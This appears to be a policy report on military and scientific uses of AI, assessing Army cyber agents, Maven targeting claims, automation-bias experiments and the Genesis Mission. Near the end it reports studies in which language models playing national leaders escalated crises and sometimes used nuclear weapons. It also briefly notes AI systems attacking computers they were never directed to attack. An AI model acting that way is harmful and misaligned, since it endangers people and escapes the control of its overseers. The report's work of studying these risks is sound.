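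Speed is the main reason to let AI act without human review. An attacker using AI could launch thousands of attacks at once, and analysts reviewing each alert by hand would fall behind. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, says the Army's monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, already detects malicious activity with a success rate of about 90%. He did not give the number of false alarms, which matters more once software is allowed to act on an alert.

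If a network records a million events a day and ten are hostile, a detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless events will still raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. An analyst can dismiss a false alarm, but an agent with permission to act could block 1,000 legitimate connections a day.

SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* lists the controls the Army has asked for, including an automatic audit trail, a master kill switch and an undo function. The undo function can reverse a mistaken change to a firewall, but not the theft of data that happens because the agent dismissed a real attack.

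The command also wants agents that attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) draws on documents that the command sent to potential contractors about an early-stage programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. The documents describe agents that would find their own way through an adversary's systems and "neutralize" targets there. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, calls the idea incredibly dangerous because AI systems have already attacked computers that nobody told them to attack.

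### Autonomous aircraft and a new command

Some of the military's most autonomous new machines carry cargo. Soldier Systems (2026) published a manufacturer's account of a modified Black Hawk helicopter's flight in Tennessee on 19 November 2026. The helicopter took off, followed the terrain at 300 feet, avoided obstacles, assessed unprepared landing sites and landed. Operators planned the mission, watched it from the ground and changed it in flight, and they could order the aircraft to hold from more than 45 nautical miles away. This is human-on-the-loop control of a task where supervisors usually have time to intervene. The company that built the autonomous pilot also ran the demonstration and wrote the account, so it is evidence of what the helicopter can do when a flight goes well, but it doesn't establish how often the helicopter fails.

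Trials of autonomous combat systems have produced even less public evidence. In June the Pentagon chose 25 companies from 133 applicants for Crucible 2, a five-day event in Florida where companies could demonstrate autonomous systems to military operators. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the organisers promised to keep human oversight. The selection came before the event, so it shows commercial interest but not how well the systems perform.

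The Wall Street Journal reported that drone boats running software from the defence company Anduril stopped responding to commands during a Navy test in 2025. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of fast development. That is reasonable, since an armed force whose tests never fail is probably running easy tests. But outsiders can judge the progress only if the Pentagon publishes both failures and successes.

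Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to expand the use of such machines. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer will lead. An interim effort, Project Agincourt, will prepare for it over the next year. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will test systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, and then decide which to expand. Combat shows how a system copes with an enemy who is trying to defeat it, but discovering a basic fault there is dangerous.

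The new command still needs approval from Congress. According to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*, which relays a press report, the Pentagon also hopes to spend nearly $55 billion on an existing drone group that is now part of a task force under Special Operations Command. Congress had not approved the money by mid-October. The Army has ordered each of its five corps to test autonomous equipment. The planned test units include an artillery battery, an armoured reconnaissance company and an obstacle-clearing company. The Army calls most of these units autonomous, but that could describe a battery that drives and loads itself but fires only on a soldier's order.

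Supporters of the new command often point to Ukraine. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties. The estimate is strong evidence that cheap drones are effective but weaker evidence for autonomy, because it does not separate drones that a pilot steers from those that find targets by themselves.

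### How much time do these systems save?

A proposal from Brazil shows what a thorough evaluation would cover. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, outline a system of agents for Brazil's three armed forces. The agents could gather evidence and suggest countermeasures, but a person would have to approve anything that affects weapons. Nobody has built the system. The researchers propose to test a prototype in a simulated exercise and measure five things:

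- how much sooner commanders receive options than with the current human process
- how well the recommendations match those of experts
- how many recommendations come with a complete trail of evidence
- how often hostile instructions succeed, and how often monitors notice an agent drifting from its task
- how long approval takes, and how often people overrule the agents

Most of the published US figures relate only to the first of these.

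| Task | Before | With AI | Who gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber workflow in the 101st Airborne Division | 100 hours | 15 hours | Head of the team that built the agent |
| Spot report for the World Cup task force | About 20 minutes | 90 seconds | Head of the team that built the agent |
| Annual report to Congress | 200 staff hours | 5 hours | The Pentagon's head of technology |

The first two come from Captain Ryan Hetrick in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. His team works alongside the soldiers who will use its tools, so the savings probably reflect real tasks. But developers tend to publicise their best results, and he did not mention an outside check. It is also unclear whether the 15 hours include time people spent checking the agent's work.

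The figure for reports to Congress rests on weaker evidence. Emil Michael was illustrating what he could do by loading his papers into a model, not reporting the result of a trial. Even if the figure is accurate, the total saving would be modest. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on each, the department would gain 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 130 full-time staff.

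Saving time on a draft also helps little if the draft is wrong. Rogelberg quotes another Pentagon official, Jacob Glassman, whose short-staffed team used GenAI.mil and declared the result its best report in five years, but the team was judging its own work. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some early users liked the portal for memos and slides, while others doubted its accuracy or saw little military value in it. The Pentagon could learn much more by giving a new tool to a randomly chosen half of its units first, then comparing the two groups on hours spent and errors found by independent reviewers.

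### Does faster targeting bring better results?

The strongest evidence of a gain concerns the number of people needed to direct artillery fire. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven through a series of exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 case study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the corps equalled the best firing efficiency in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* identifies the benchmark as a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Tom's Hardware puts the corps' team at about 20.

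The study deserves more weight than a sales presentation because neither the Army nor Palantir wrote it, but its comparison is loose. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the corps was refining a system in exercises. Sensors, computers and communications also improved over the two decades, so some of the saving would have come without AI. A cleaner test would have two similar teams plan the same strikes, one with Maven and one without.

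A larger claim concerns the war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system. But the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range, and planners can prepare the opening targets of a war long in advance. Maven may well have made a large difference, but the tenfold figure does not show how much of the increase was due to Maven.

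Maven's speed also matters less than it might seem, because US forces struck targets much more slowly than it can recommend them. The head of the agency that then oversaw Maven said in March that it can produce 1,000 target recommendations an hour. At that rate, each member of a team of 20 reviewers would have 72 seconds per recommendation, without a break. But Stanley says Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which averages about 14 an hour. Human approval could be a serious check at that pace, though hardly at 1,000 an hour. Whether it was depends on how many people reviewed each target and what evidence they saw, which these totals do not include.

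The totals also don't measure accuracy. In earlier tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, and it did worse outside the desert landscapes that dominated its training data. Newer models may have closed that gap. To show that they have, the Pentagon would need to publish how often Maven's proposals were right, how often officers rejected them and how many strikes hit something they should not have.

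There is even less public evidence of gains in intelligence analysis, one of the two benefits that national security practitioners rated highest. Terrill cites officials who say that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day for intelligence and operations. No staff could read that much, so the system must be reaching material that analysts would otherwise miss. But the figure doesn't show how many useful warnings result, and the successes that would prove the benefit are probably secret.

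Faster targeting can also shift the bottleneck to supply. Stanley told the September conference that the department has often underestimated how long wars last, and he questioned whether its supply chains could sustain a pace of 13,000 strikes in 38 days for months or years. The war also showed that the department needed a clearer picture of its remaining munitions. Maven's managers are now extending it to logistics, where gains could be easier to measure than on the battlefield because the department can check whether shells reach the battery in time.

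## What has AI gained for scientific research?

AI has sped up some steps in research, such as tuning the programs that run on supercomputers, but there is far less evidence that it has sped up discovery itself. The biggest US attempt to speed up discovery is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy leads. In its first year, it attracted more than 5,000 proposals, selected 297 projects and received billions of dollars in pledges. Most of the projects are funded by nine-month grants that the department announced in July 2026, so their results aren't due until spring 2027 at the earliest. So far, officials have mostly cited plans, partners and a few early estimates.

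### The platform and the projects

Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), opens by describing the country as in "a race for global technology dominance". Its goal is to make American science and engineering twice as productive within ten years and to double their "impact" as well, according to a department press release quoted by McKenzie (2025).

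The main tool is a shared computing system, the American Science and Security Platform. COSSA's *Trump Administration launches AI-focused ‘Genesis Mission’* quotes the order's instruction to use federal datasets to train scientific foundation models and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. A scientific foundation model is a large model trained on measurements and simulations, and researchers can adapt it to many tasks. The platform will join such models to supercomputers, simulation tools and robotic laboratories, according to Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission*.

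The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) calls the platform "closed-loop". In a closed loop, a model proposes designs, a simulation rejects the poor ones, and a robotic laboratory tests the rest. The measurements go back into the data, which improves the next proposals.

Each part of this loop needs work. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and head of Genesis, says in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that putting data on a website does not make it ready for AI. A model may also need details such as which instrument took a measurement and at what settings. Teams have prepared hundreds of datasets, but Gil says a huge amount of this work remains, and many scientific instruments still need upgrades.

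The department organises the research around national challenges in energy, nuclear science, national security, advanced technology and health. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Washington think tank IFP, lists 26. The department's call for projects drew about two and a half times as many proposals as its next largest call, Gil says in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). In July the department picked 278 proposals, fewer than 6% of the total. Universities lead 168 of these projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The winners get access to agent software, commercial AI models and the laboratories' supercomputers.

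In October, the department added 12 larger projects, worth $159 million in total, and a few smaller ones. In one, the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin (a computer model that mimics a machine's behaviour) of its fusion device, SPARC. The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* explains that the team will train fast approximations of slow simulations so operators can plan the next fusion pulse from the control room. Another team will develop AI to run particle accelerators, which can have up to a million control variables.

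### Nuclear weapons and other security work

Genesis also includes laboratories from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The largest July award, however, is for nuclear energy. The department plans to spend $60 million over three years using AI to deliver nuclear facilities faster and more safely. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* mentions another nuclear project, in which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will use 3D models to help store nuclear waste safely.

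The Pentagon is one of the mission's largest funders. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was on track to commit over $200 million for 2026 and over $1.3 billion for 2027. If both sums count towards the $5 billion that federal agencies have pledged, the Pentagon's share is about 30%.

Outsiders can see much less of what this money will buy. None of the 12 large projects announced in October is about weapons, although some could help the armed forces. For example, Fermilab will learn to speed up the design of microchips that survive space and high radiation, which are useful in military satellites as well as in physics experiments. Any gains in maintaining warheads will be harder to judge, because independent scientists can't repeat secret work.

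### Who pays for it?

The mission's headline figures combine very different kinds of support.

| Contributor | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies together | Over $5 billion | Awards and other funding, datasets, use of facilities |
| Companies and other partners | $2.5 billion | Computing power, access to models, AI tokens |
| Department of Energy | $434 million | Its own spending on the first year's 297 grants |
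| NASA | Over $100 million | Its estimate for the next few years |

The $5 billion may include little new money. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports that agencies contribute datasets and facilities as well as funding. UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, citing a Science news report, puts the department's own grants at $159 million, less than a tenth of the $5 billion. Partners' pledges are also hard to value. Google, for example, committed $40 million in cloud credits and tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for. A credit costs Google less than its list price, and it is worth that price to a laboratory only if the laboratory would otherwise have bought the service.

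Congress has been less supportive than the partners. FedScoop reports that both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's new AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would instead allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. Until lawmakers agree on a budget, a stopgap that expires on 11 December 2026 keeps the department at last year's funding levels. Gil wants a bipartisan law to protect the programme from future political changes, according to Axios.

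The dispute extends to the rest of federal science. Trump asked Congress for $4.0 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2027, down from about $8.8 billion. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) quotes Asad Ramzanali, a former Biden official, who welcomes the Genesis money but worries about a 55% cut to an agency that funded decades of research behind today's AI. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators, unlike the House, have proposed a modest increase for the foundation.

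Some scientists also complain that Genesis takes money from existing research. The Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026) reported in April that the department would redirect about 10% of existing research budgets in its Office of Science, the largest US funder of the physical sciences. Members of Congress cited a Nature article alleging that about $1.5 billion had moved from the National Science Foundation to White House initiatives such as Genesis. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, did not settle how much money had moved. He replied that the White House does not choose individual proposals and referred questions about allocation to the foundation, according to UIDP, a group that connects universities and companies.

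*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil rejects the charge that his office is diverting research funds. Department officials have also suggested that the money may return to researchers through later awards, as it has for some. *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) describes Farren Isaacs, a Yale biologist who learned in January that a federal programme supporting his work was ending. He then won a Genesis award because his laboratory was already using AI to design genomes. A biologist whose work doesn't need AI would have had a harder time. Money can therefore return to the same scientists while some lines of research lose support, and any estimate of what Genesis has gained should subtract what that research would have found.

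Gil defends the spending partly as competition with China. In June, the department also agreed to a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan for the mission. At face value, that is more than twice what the department spent on its own first-year grants, though sharing information helps in a different way than paying for experiments.

### Searching for better code

The clearest gain reported so far comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Researchers there connected Google's AlphaEvolve to the Frontier supercomputer to try to make scientific programs run faster and use less energy.

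AlphaEvolve works by organised trial and error. Researchers supply a working program and a way to score changes to it. The system writes many variants, scores each one, and uses the most promising as the starting point for the next round. Because it can try more ideas than a human expert has time for, it can also explore unlikely ones.

The choice of score is critical because a score that rewarded only speed would favour fast programs even when their answers were wrong. Mixed precision, for example, saves time and energy by storing some of a program's numbers with fewer digits, but it can ruin the result if the program rounds the wrong numbers. Oscar Hernandez, a senior computer scientist at the laboratory, told MeriTalk that his team therefore used scores that emphasised correctness while encouraging mixed precision. Experts still test and review the code before anyone uses it in research.

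Hernandez says that work that could take months or even years took "something like days". Both the baseline and the gain are his own estimates. He didn't describe a trial in which experts worked on the same program without AlphaEvolve, or mention any outside check. It is also unclear whether the days include the expert review.

His estimate measures how quickly the team found improvements, not how much faster the programs became. The speedup probably matters more for science, because researchers may run the same program for years. A three-day search that makes a program 2% faster could be less useful than a three-month search that makes it 30% faster. Oak Ridge could show how much the programs improved by publishing their running times and energy use before and after the changes, and letting another laboratory repeat the measurements.

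### Proposing hypotheses

AI is well suited to code because a computer can test a variant quickly and with few resources. Testing a scientific hypothesis usually requires a physical experiment, so a bad suggestion wastes more time and resources.

In one of the October projects, researchers led by the University of Illinois plan to use AI to find better ways of extracting rare-earth elements, which are hard to separate because they are so similar chemically. According to The Vanguard USA, chemical language models will propose molecules that bind a chosen rare earth and release it when researchers switch them electrically. These models learn patterns in chemical structures much as large language models learn patterns in text. The researchers will then test the predictions with laboratory experiments and neutron measurements.

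This division of labour is sensible because the model's confidence never counts as evidence. But the project has only just received its award, so it has no baseline or gain to report yet. A useful baseline would be the success rate of molecules chosen by experienced chemists. If one in 50 of their molecules worked and one in ten of the model's did, the team would need to make a fifth as many molecules for each success. Without such a comparison, a working molecule would show that the model can make a good suggestion, but not that it chooses better than chemists do.

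Oak Ridge is also exploring AI "co-scientists" that read the literature and propose hypotheses more broadly. These systems may be harder to evaluate, because a hypothesis drawn from thousands of papers can look new to one specialist and familiar to another.

### Running the experiments

The software in a self-driving laboratory chooses the next experiment by using earlier results to predict how untested options would turn out. It usually balances testing options that look promising against testing those whose outcomes are uncertain.

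A self-driving laboratory can save time by running experiments faster and by choosing them better, and evaluations should measure the two effects separately. Suppose a team runs five experiments a day and needs 200 to find a good battery material, which takes 40 days. A self-driving laboratory runs 20 a day and needs only 100, so it finishes in five days. It is eight times faster, with a factor of four from the robots and a factor of two from the software's choices. A robot following a fixed list of experiments would have finished in ten days without any AI.

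Genesis has announced goals for this kind of work, but no gains have been measured yet. A Northeastern University team will build an AI assistant to tune equipment at the Facility for Rare Isotope Beams in Michigan. The team hopes to free hundreds of research hours a year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. Saving 300 hours, for example, would free about 3% of the hours in a year. The facility should be able to test the gain easily by comparing its operating logs from before and after the assistant is introduced.

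### When does a faster step mean a faster discovery?

Even a large, well-verified gain on one step may do little for the whole project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes a 20-day step ten times faster. That step now takes 2 days and the rest still takes 80, so the project takes 82 days, 18% less than before.

If AI speeds up a share *p* of a project by a factor of *s*, it saves *p* × (1 − 1/*s*) of the total time.

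| Share of the project that AI speeds up | Time saved if ten times faster | If a hundred times faster | If instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 19.8% | 20% |
| 50% | 45% | 49.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 81% | 89.1% | 90% |

Applying AI to more of a project usually saves more time than further speeding up a step it already accelerates. If one step takes 20 days of a 100-day project, making it ten times faster saves 18 days, and making it instant saves only two more. To halve the project's length with tenfold gains, AI would have to speed up about 56% of the work.

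Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that Gil expects AI to one day accelerate research a hundredfold. Speeding up a whole project that much would require AI to accelerate at least 99% of the work, including building equipment, waiting for reactions and persuading other scientists. A hundredfold speedup is much more plausible for single steps. For example, Fermilab's chip project aims to cut some design processes from months to minutes, but a factory still has to make the chip and engineers have to test it under radiation.

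AI can also lengthen other steps. Hernandez warns that AI generates so much material that "we're starting to become the bottleneck in verifying it". If the 18 days saved in the example led to 18 extra days of checking, the project would finish no sooner. Scientists must also decide whether a proposed experiment is safe and whether others can reproduce its findings, and having more proposals doesn't make either task easier.

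But the calculation assumes that scientists do the same project in less time. They may instead use the time saved on one step to try many more designs and find one they would otherwise have missed. A faster simulation could also let Oak Ridge's researchers examine more scenarios for future water supplies in the southeastern United States, even if the study takes just as long. Time saved would then understate the benefit, and researchers would have to show that the extra designs or scenarios led to better results.

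### How could anyone measure a doubling?

Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year. Productivity is output divided by cost, so it would not change if Genesis doubled both research results and research spending. The cost should therefore include donated computing and staff time as well as grants. The department also needs to choose a starting year and decide what counts as output.

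Papers and patents are easy to count, but AI also makes them easier to write, so their number could double without any increase in knowledge. According to Converge Digest, the order's annual reports must track the platform's readiness, links between laboratories, workforce participation, research outputs and partnerships. Most of these measure the programme's activity rather than what it has added to knowledge.

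"Impact" is even harder to define, because it depends on what the research is for, and a programme could succeed by one standard and fail by another. Kratsios compares the administration's plans with the expansion of American science after the Second World War. The historian Patrick McCray told Riddle that Roosevelt referred to a war against disease in the request to his science adviser, while the current language emphasises getting ahead much more.

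IFP points out that the Manhattan Project, to which officials compare Genesis, had one goal. IFP wants the department to provide clearer goals and quantifiable measures, and Congress to provide more money if it does. Independent experts could track a few targets with known histories, such as the time and cost of building a nuclear facility. This would be harder to manipulate than a count of papers, but it would favour engineering over basic research, where nobody knows in advance what the target should be.

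The department's thousands of rejected proposals also give it an unusual opportunity to test the effect of its funding. It could follow teams that narrowly won or narrowly missed funding, then have reviewers judge their results without knowing which teams were funded. Kratsios and the White House budget director have already told science agencies to study which of their programmes have the greatest impact. A few years of data might be enough to detect a large effect. Because rejected teams can still buy many of the same commercial models, the comparison would measure what Genesis adds rather than the full effect of AI on research.

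## How could AI errors lead to wrong or escalating military decisions?

In a military operation, the first clear sign of an AI error may be the damage it does, whereas a wrong prediction in a laboratory usually leads to a failed experiment and the next measurement exposes it. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace the accidents partly to the automated system that tracks aircraft and distinguishes friendly ones from hostile missiles. The system made a mistake, and the crews routinely relied on its automated settings. Newer AI systems can make more kinds of mistake than the Patriot and can produce fluent explanations for them.

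### How an error travels from sensor to action

Davidovic imagines an agent that reads a patrol's report of enemy vehicles gathering near a tree line at dusk. It matches the report with unusual heat readings from the night before and flags a probable threat, without an analyst labelling any of the data. She uses the example to explain why armed forces want such agents, but the agent could go wrong at several points in this process.

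Errors can first enter when a model interprets sensor data. A model that learned to recognise vehicles in one landscape may misread them in another, as Maven did outside the desert. It might label heat signatures from tractors as armoured vehicles with a high confidence score. The score reflects how closely the image resembles examples from training, so it can stay high in conditions where the model is often wrong.

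Stale data can do as much harm as mislabeled data. Suppose an agent is using heat readings that are a day old, and the vehicles that caused them may have left. If the agent omits the time of the readings from its notes, it will treat the vehicles as still there in every later step. An agent's memory helps it connect events over several days, but it also leads the agent to keep relying on old mistakes.

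A language model can also invent facts. If a patrol reports "vehicles", the model's summary might refer to three armoured carriers because that fits the rest of the account. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. An officer who would call to check if the screen went blank may not do so when a well-written summary contains a wrong number.

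Finally, the summary may sound more certain than the evidence allows. The agent interpreted the heat readings in light of the patrol's report, so the thermal imagery adds much less evidence than an independent source would. The wording "Patrol report and thermal imagery confirm enemy vehicles" wrongly suggests that the two sources are independent.

One of these errors can lead to others. In the design that Davidovic expects, one component writes a plain-language description of the situation, such as "the force is tracking trucks in a remote area", and the other components use it to interpret their own readings. If radar measures a vehicle at 45 miles per hour and a camera measures 38, the agent might conclude that both sensors see the same truck from different angles. That conclusion is often right, and older software would need special rules to reach it. But if there were two vehicles and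 one was an ambulance, the agent's map would leave out the ambulance.

The evidence that would reveal an AI agent's mistake may have been processed several steps before the report reaches a commander. A reviewer therefore needs the agent's conclusion along with the original image, the time it was taken and any readings the agent discounted.

### What if most of the vehicles are harmless?

Even a detector that rarely errs can produce mostly false alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are real targets. A detector finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 vehicles. It raises 95 true alarms and 198 false ones, so only 32% of its alarms are correct. Its maker could still accurately report that it classifies 98% of all vehicles correctly.

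Human review can make the list much more accurate. If reviewers keep every true alarm and reject 80% of the false ones, about 40 harmless vehicles remain and 71% of the list is correct. If they rush and reject only 20% of the false alarms, while still keeping every true one, about 158 harmless vehicles remain and only 37% of the list is correct. The hurried review is barely better than no review, even though a person has approved every target.

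One reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the 293 alarms would need about 24 hours to review them all. At one minute each, the review would take less than five hours.

The quality of the list also depends on where and when the detector is used. In the table, the detection rate stays at 95% while one other condition changes at a time.

| Situation | Right without review | Right if reviewers reject 80% of false alarms | Right if they reject 20% |
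|---|---|---|---|
| 100 targets, 2% of harmless vehicles flagged | 32% | 71% | 37% |
| Unfamiliar terrain: 100 targets, 6% flagged | 14% | 44% | 17% |
| Late in a campaign: 20 targets, 2% flagged | 9% | 32% | 11% |

The last row shows that the same detector produces a less accurate list as an air campaign destroys real targets, because fewer remain among the same number of harmless vehicles. By then, officers who have seen the detector succeed for weeks may be checking its list less.

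Review also does not recover the five targets that the detector missed. The assumption that reviewers keep every true alarm is optimistic. If they rejected a fifth of the true alarms, 24 real targets would escape instead of five. An armed force that measures only how many false alarms its reviewers catch could end up with reviewers who reject almost everything.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

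Whether reviewers reject 80% of the false alarms or 20% depends partly on automation bias. This bias can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the system gave no alert (an error of omission), as with the five missed targets.

In one of the largest experiments on the first form, published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own armed forces or to an adversary. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

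After most answers, participants received advice and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. After adjusting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that when an algorithm advised them, people with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice, while more knowledge seems to make them more selective.

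People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. When the adviser was well tested, participants followed the human analyst most often, but they preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still in training.

The experiment is weaker evidence of automation bias than its size suggests, because switching is not always a mistake. Someone who misidentified an aircraft and then took good advice used the system well, but the main analysis counts that switch the same as a switch to a wrong answer. Participants also averaged only 53% during practice, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to want help. The far end of the curve is based on few people, since only 25 in the whole sample answered both questions about AI correctly.

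Kahn and colleagues' newer study distinguishes switches to a right answer from switches to a wrong one. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%.

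Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that the advice changed the cadets' answers 8.3% of the time and the public's 18.2%.

Both groups appeared to reject correct advice much more often, in 44% and 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use even good advice from a machine. But their cadet sample of 516 trials is close to the total number of easy rounds with any AI advice, so it probably includes trials in which cadets kept an answer that already matched the advice. The true rate of aversion may therefore be much lower.

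The cadets' better result with wrong advice is encouraging for military training, though the study can't show that training caused it. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52% in the comparison group, and people who already know the answer are harder to mislead. The statistical adjustment accounts for practice scores, but five aircraft are a rough measure of skill. The two surveys also took place three years apart. The training explanation fits well with the finding that cadets were almost twice as likely to switch when the adviser, human or machine, had been well tested, while testing made little difference to the comparison group.

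Real reviewers work under conditions that a 12-minute survey can't recreate. They may be tired, their superiors may expect quick approvals, and they become less vigilant when a system has been right hundreds of times. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more such errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Making a detector more accurate could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

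Trusting an automated system too little can also cost lives. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that reading with their own. They needed a quick way to check whether they or the system was wrong, and telling them to be more sceptical of the system would not have provided one.

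### AI-supported targeting in Gaza and Iran

Investigators of a mistaken strike have a harder task than experimenters because they need to reconstruct what a system actually showed an officer. In Gaza, Israel has used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender. Kahn and colleagues report that these generated targeting recommendations and searched large databases of suspected combatants.

Early press reports claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike that Lavender suggested. Kahn and colleagues consider this probably incorrect, based on a later Washington Post investigation. They think the results reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders would accept under their rules of engagement. The Israeli military said in 2024 that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts must examine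 each target independently.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important decision came before the final approval. A commander who accepts weaker evidence gets more names, including more wrong ones, and each reviewer can follow the rules and still approve a civilian as a target. This would be a failure of policy more than of automation bias, and training reviewers would do little to fix it. The account doesn't establish how often Lavender was wrong or how carefully analysts examined each name. The official reply doesn't settle these questions either, because a database used to cross-check intelligence can still determine whose name an analyst looks at.

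The use of AI in the 2026 campaign against Iran is not itself in dispute. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Bloomberg report, say that US Central Command used Maven extensively and that senior commanders received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Palantir has responded to concerns about control by saying that people approve each target.

Neither the speed of targeting nor a reviewer's approval shows whether the targets were right. To link a mistaken strike to Maven, an investigator would need the original images, the label and its confidence score, a record of what the reviewer saw and for how long, and an independent account of what the weapon hit. Without those records, neither critics nor officials can show whether the software caused a particular error, because an old map, a wrong tip from an informant or a missile that missed could all cause the same damage.

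### How speed shortens deliberation

An AI error about a single target can kill many people, and misjudging another country's intentions can start or widen a war. Such misjudgments are more likely when decisions are rushed, and survey respondents feared this loss of deliberation more than any other military risk of AI. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that AI may leave less time to respond and make failures harder to deal with.

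Using AI to speed up military decisions can leave less time to catch errors, even if the faster process makes no more of them. Suppose a system wrongly reports that an adversary is fuelling its missiles, and a second satellite will pass over the site in 30 minutes. If leaders take an hour to decide, the new image can correct the report before they act. If an AI system prepares the options in five minutes and leaders decide in ten, the image arrives too late.

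Rivalry makes it hard to regain lost decision time. A government that expects its adversary to decide in ten minutes may feel that it can't take an hour, even if both would be safer taking one. Each side also has to interpret the other's faster moves. An exercise that grows within minutes because software has redirected ships and aircraft can look like preparation for an attack, and the other side's response then seems to confirm the fear of one.

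### Nuclear crises between language models

In an early test of how language models behave in such crises, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put models in charge of invented countries. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases a race ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are now old, so the study matters mainly because it raised the question of how models behave in crises.

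*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a much more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

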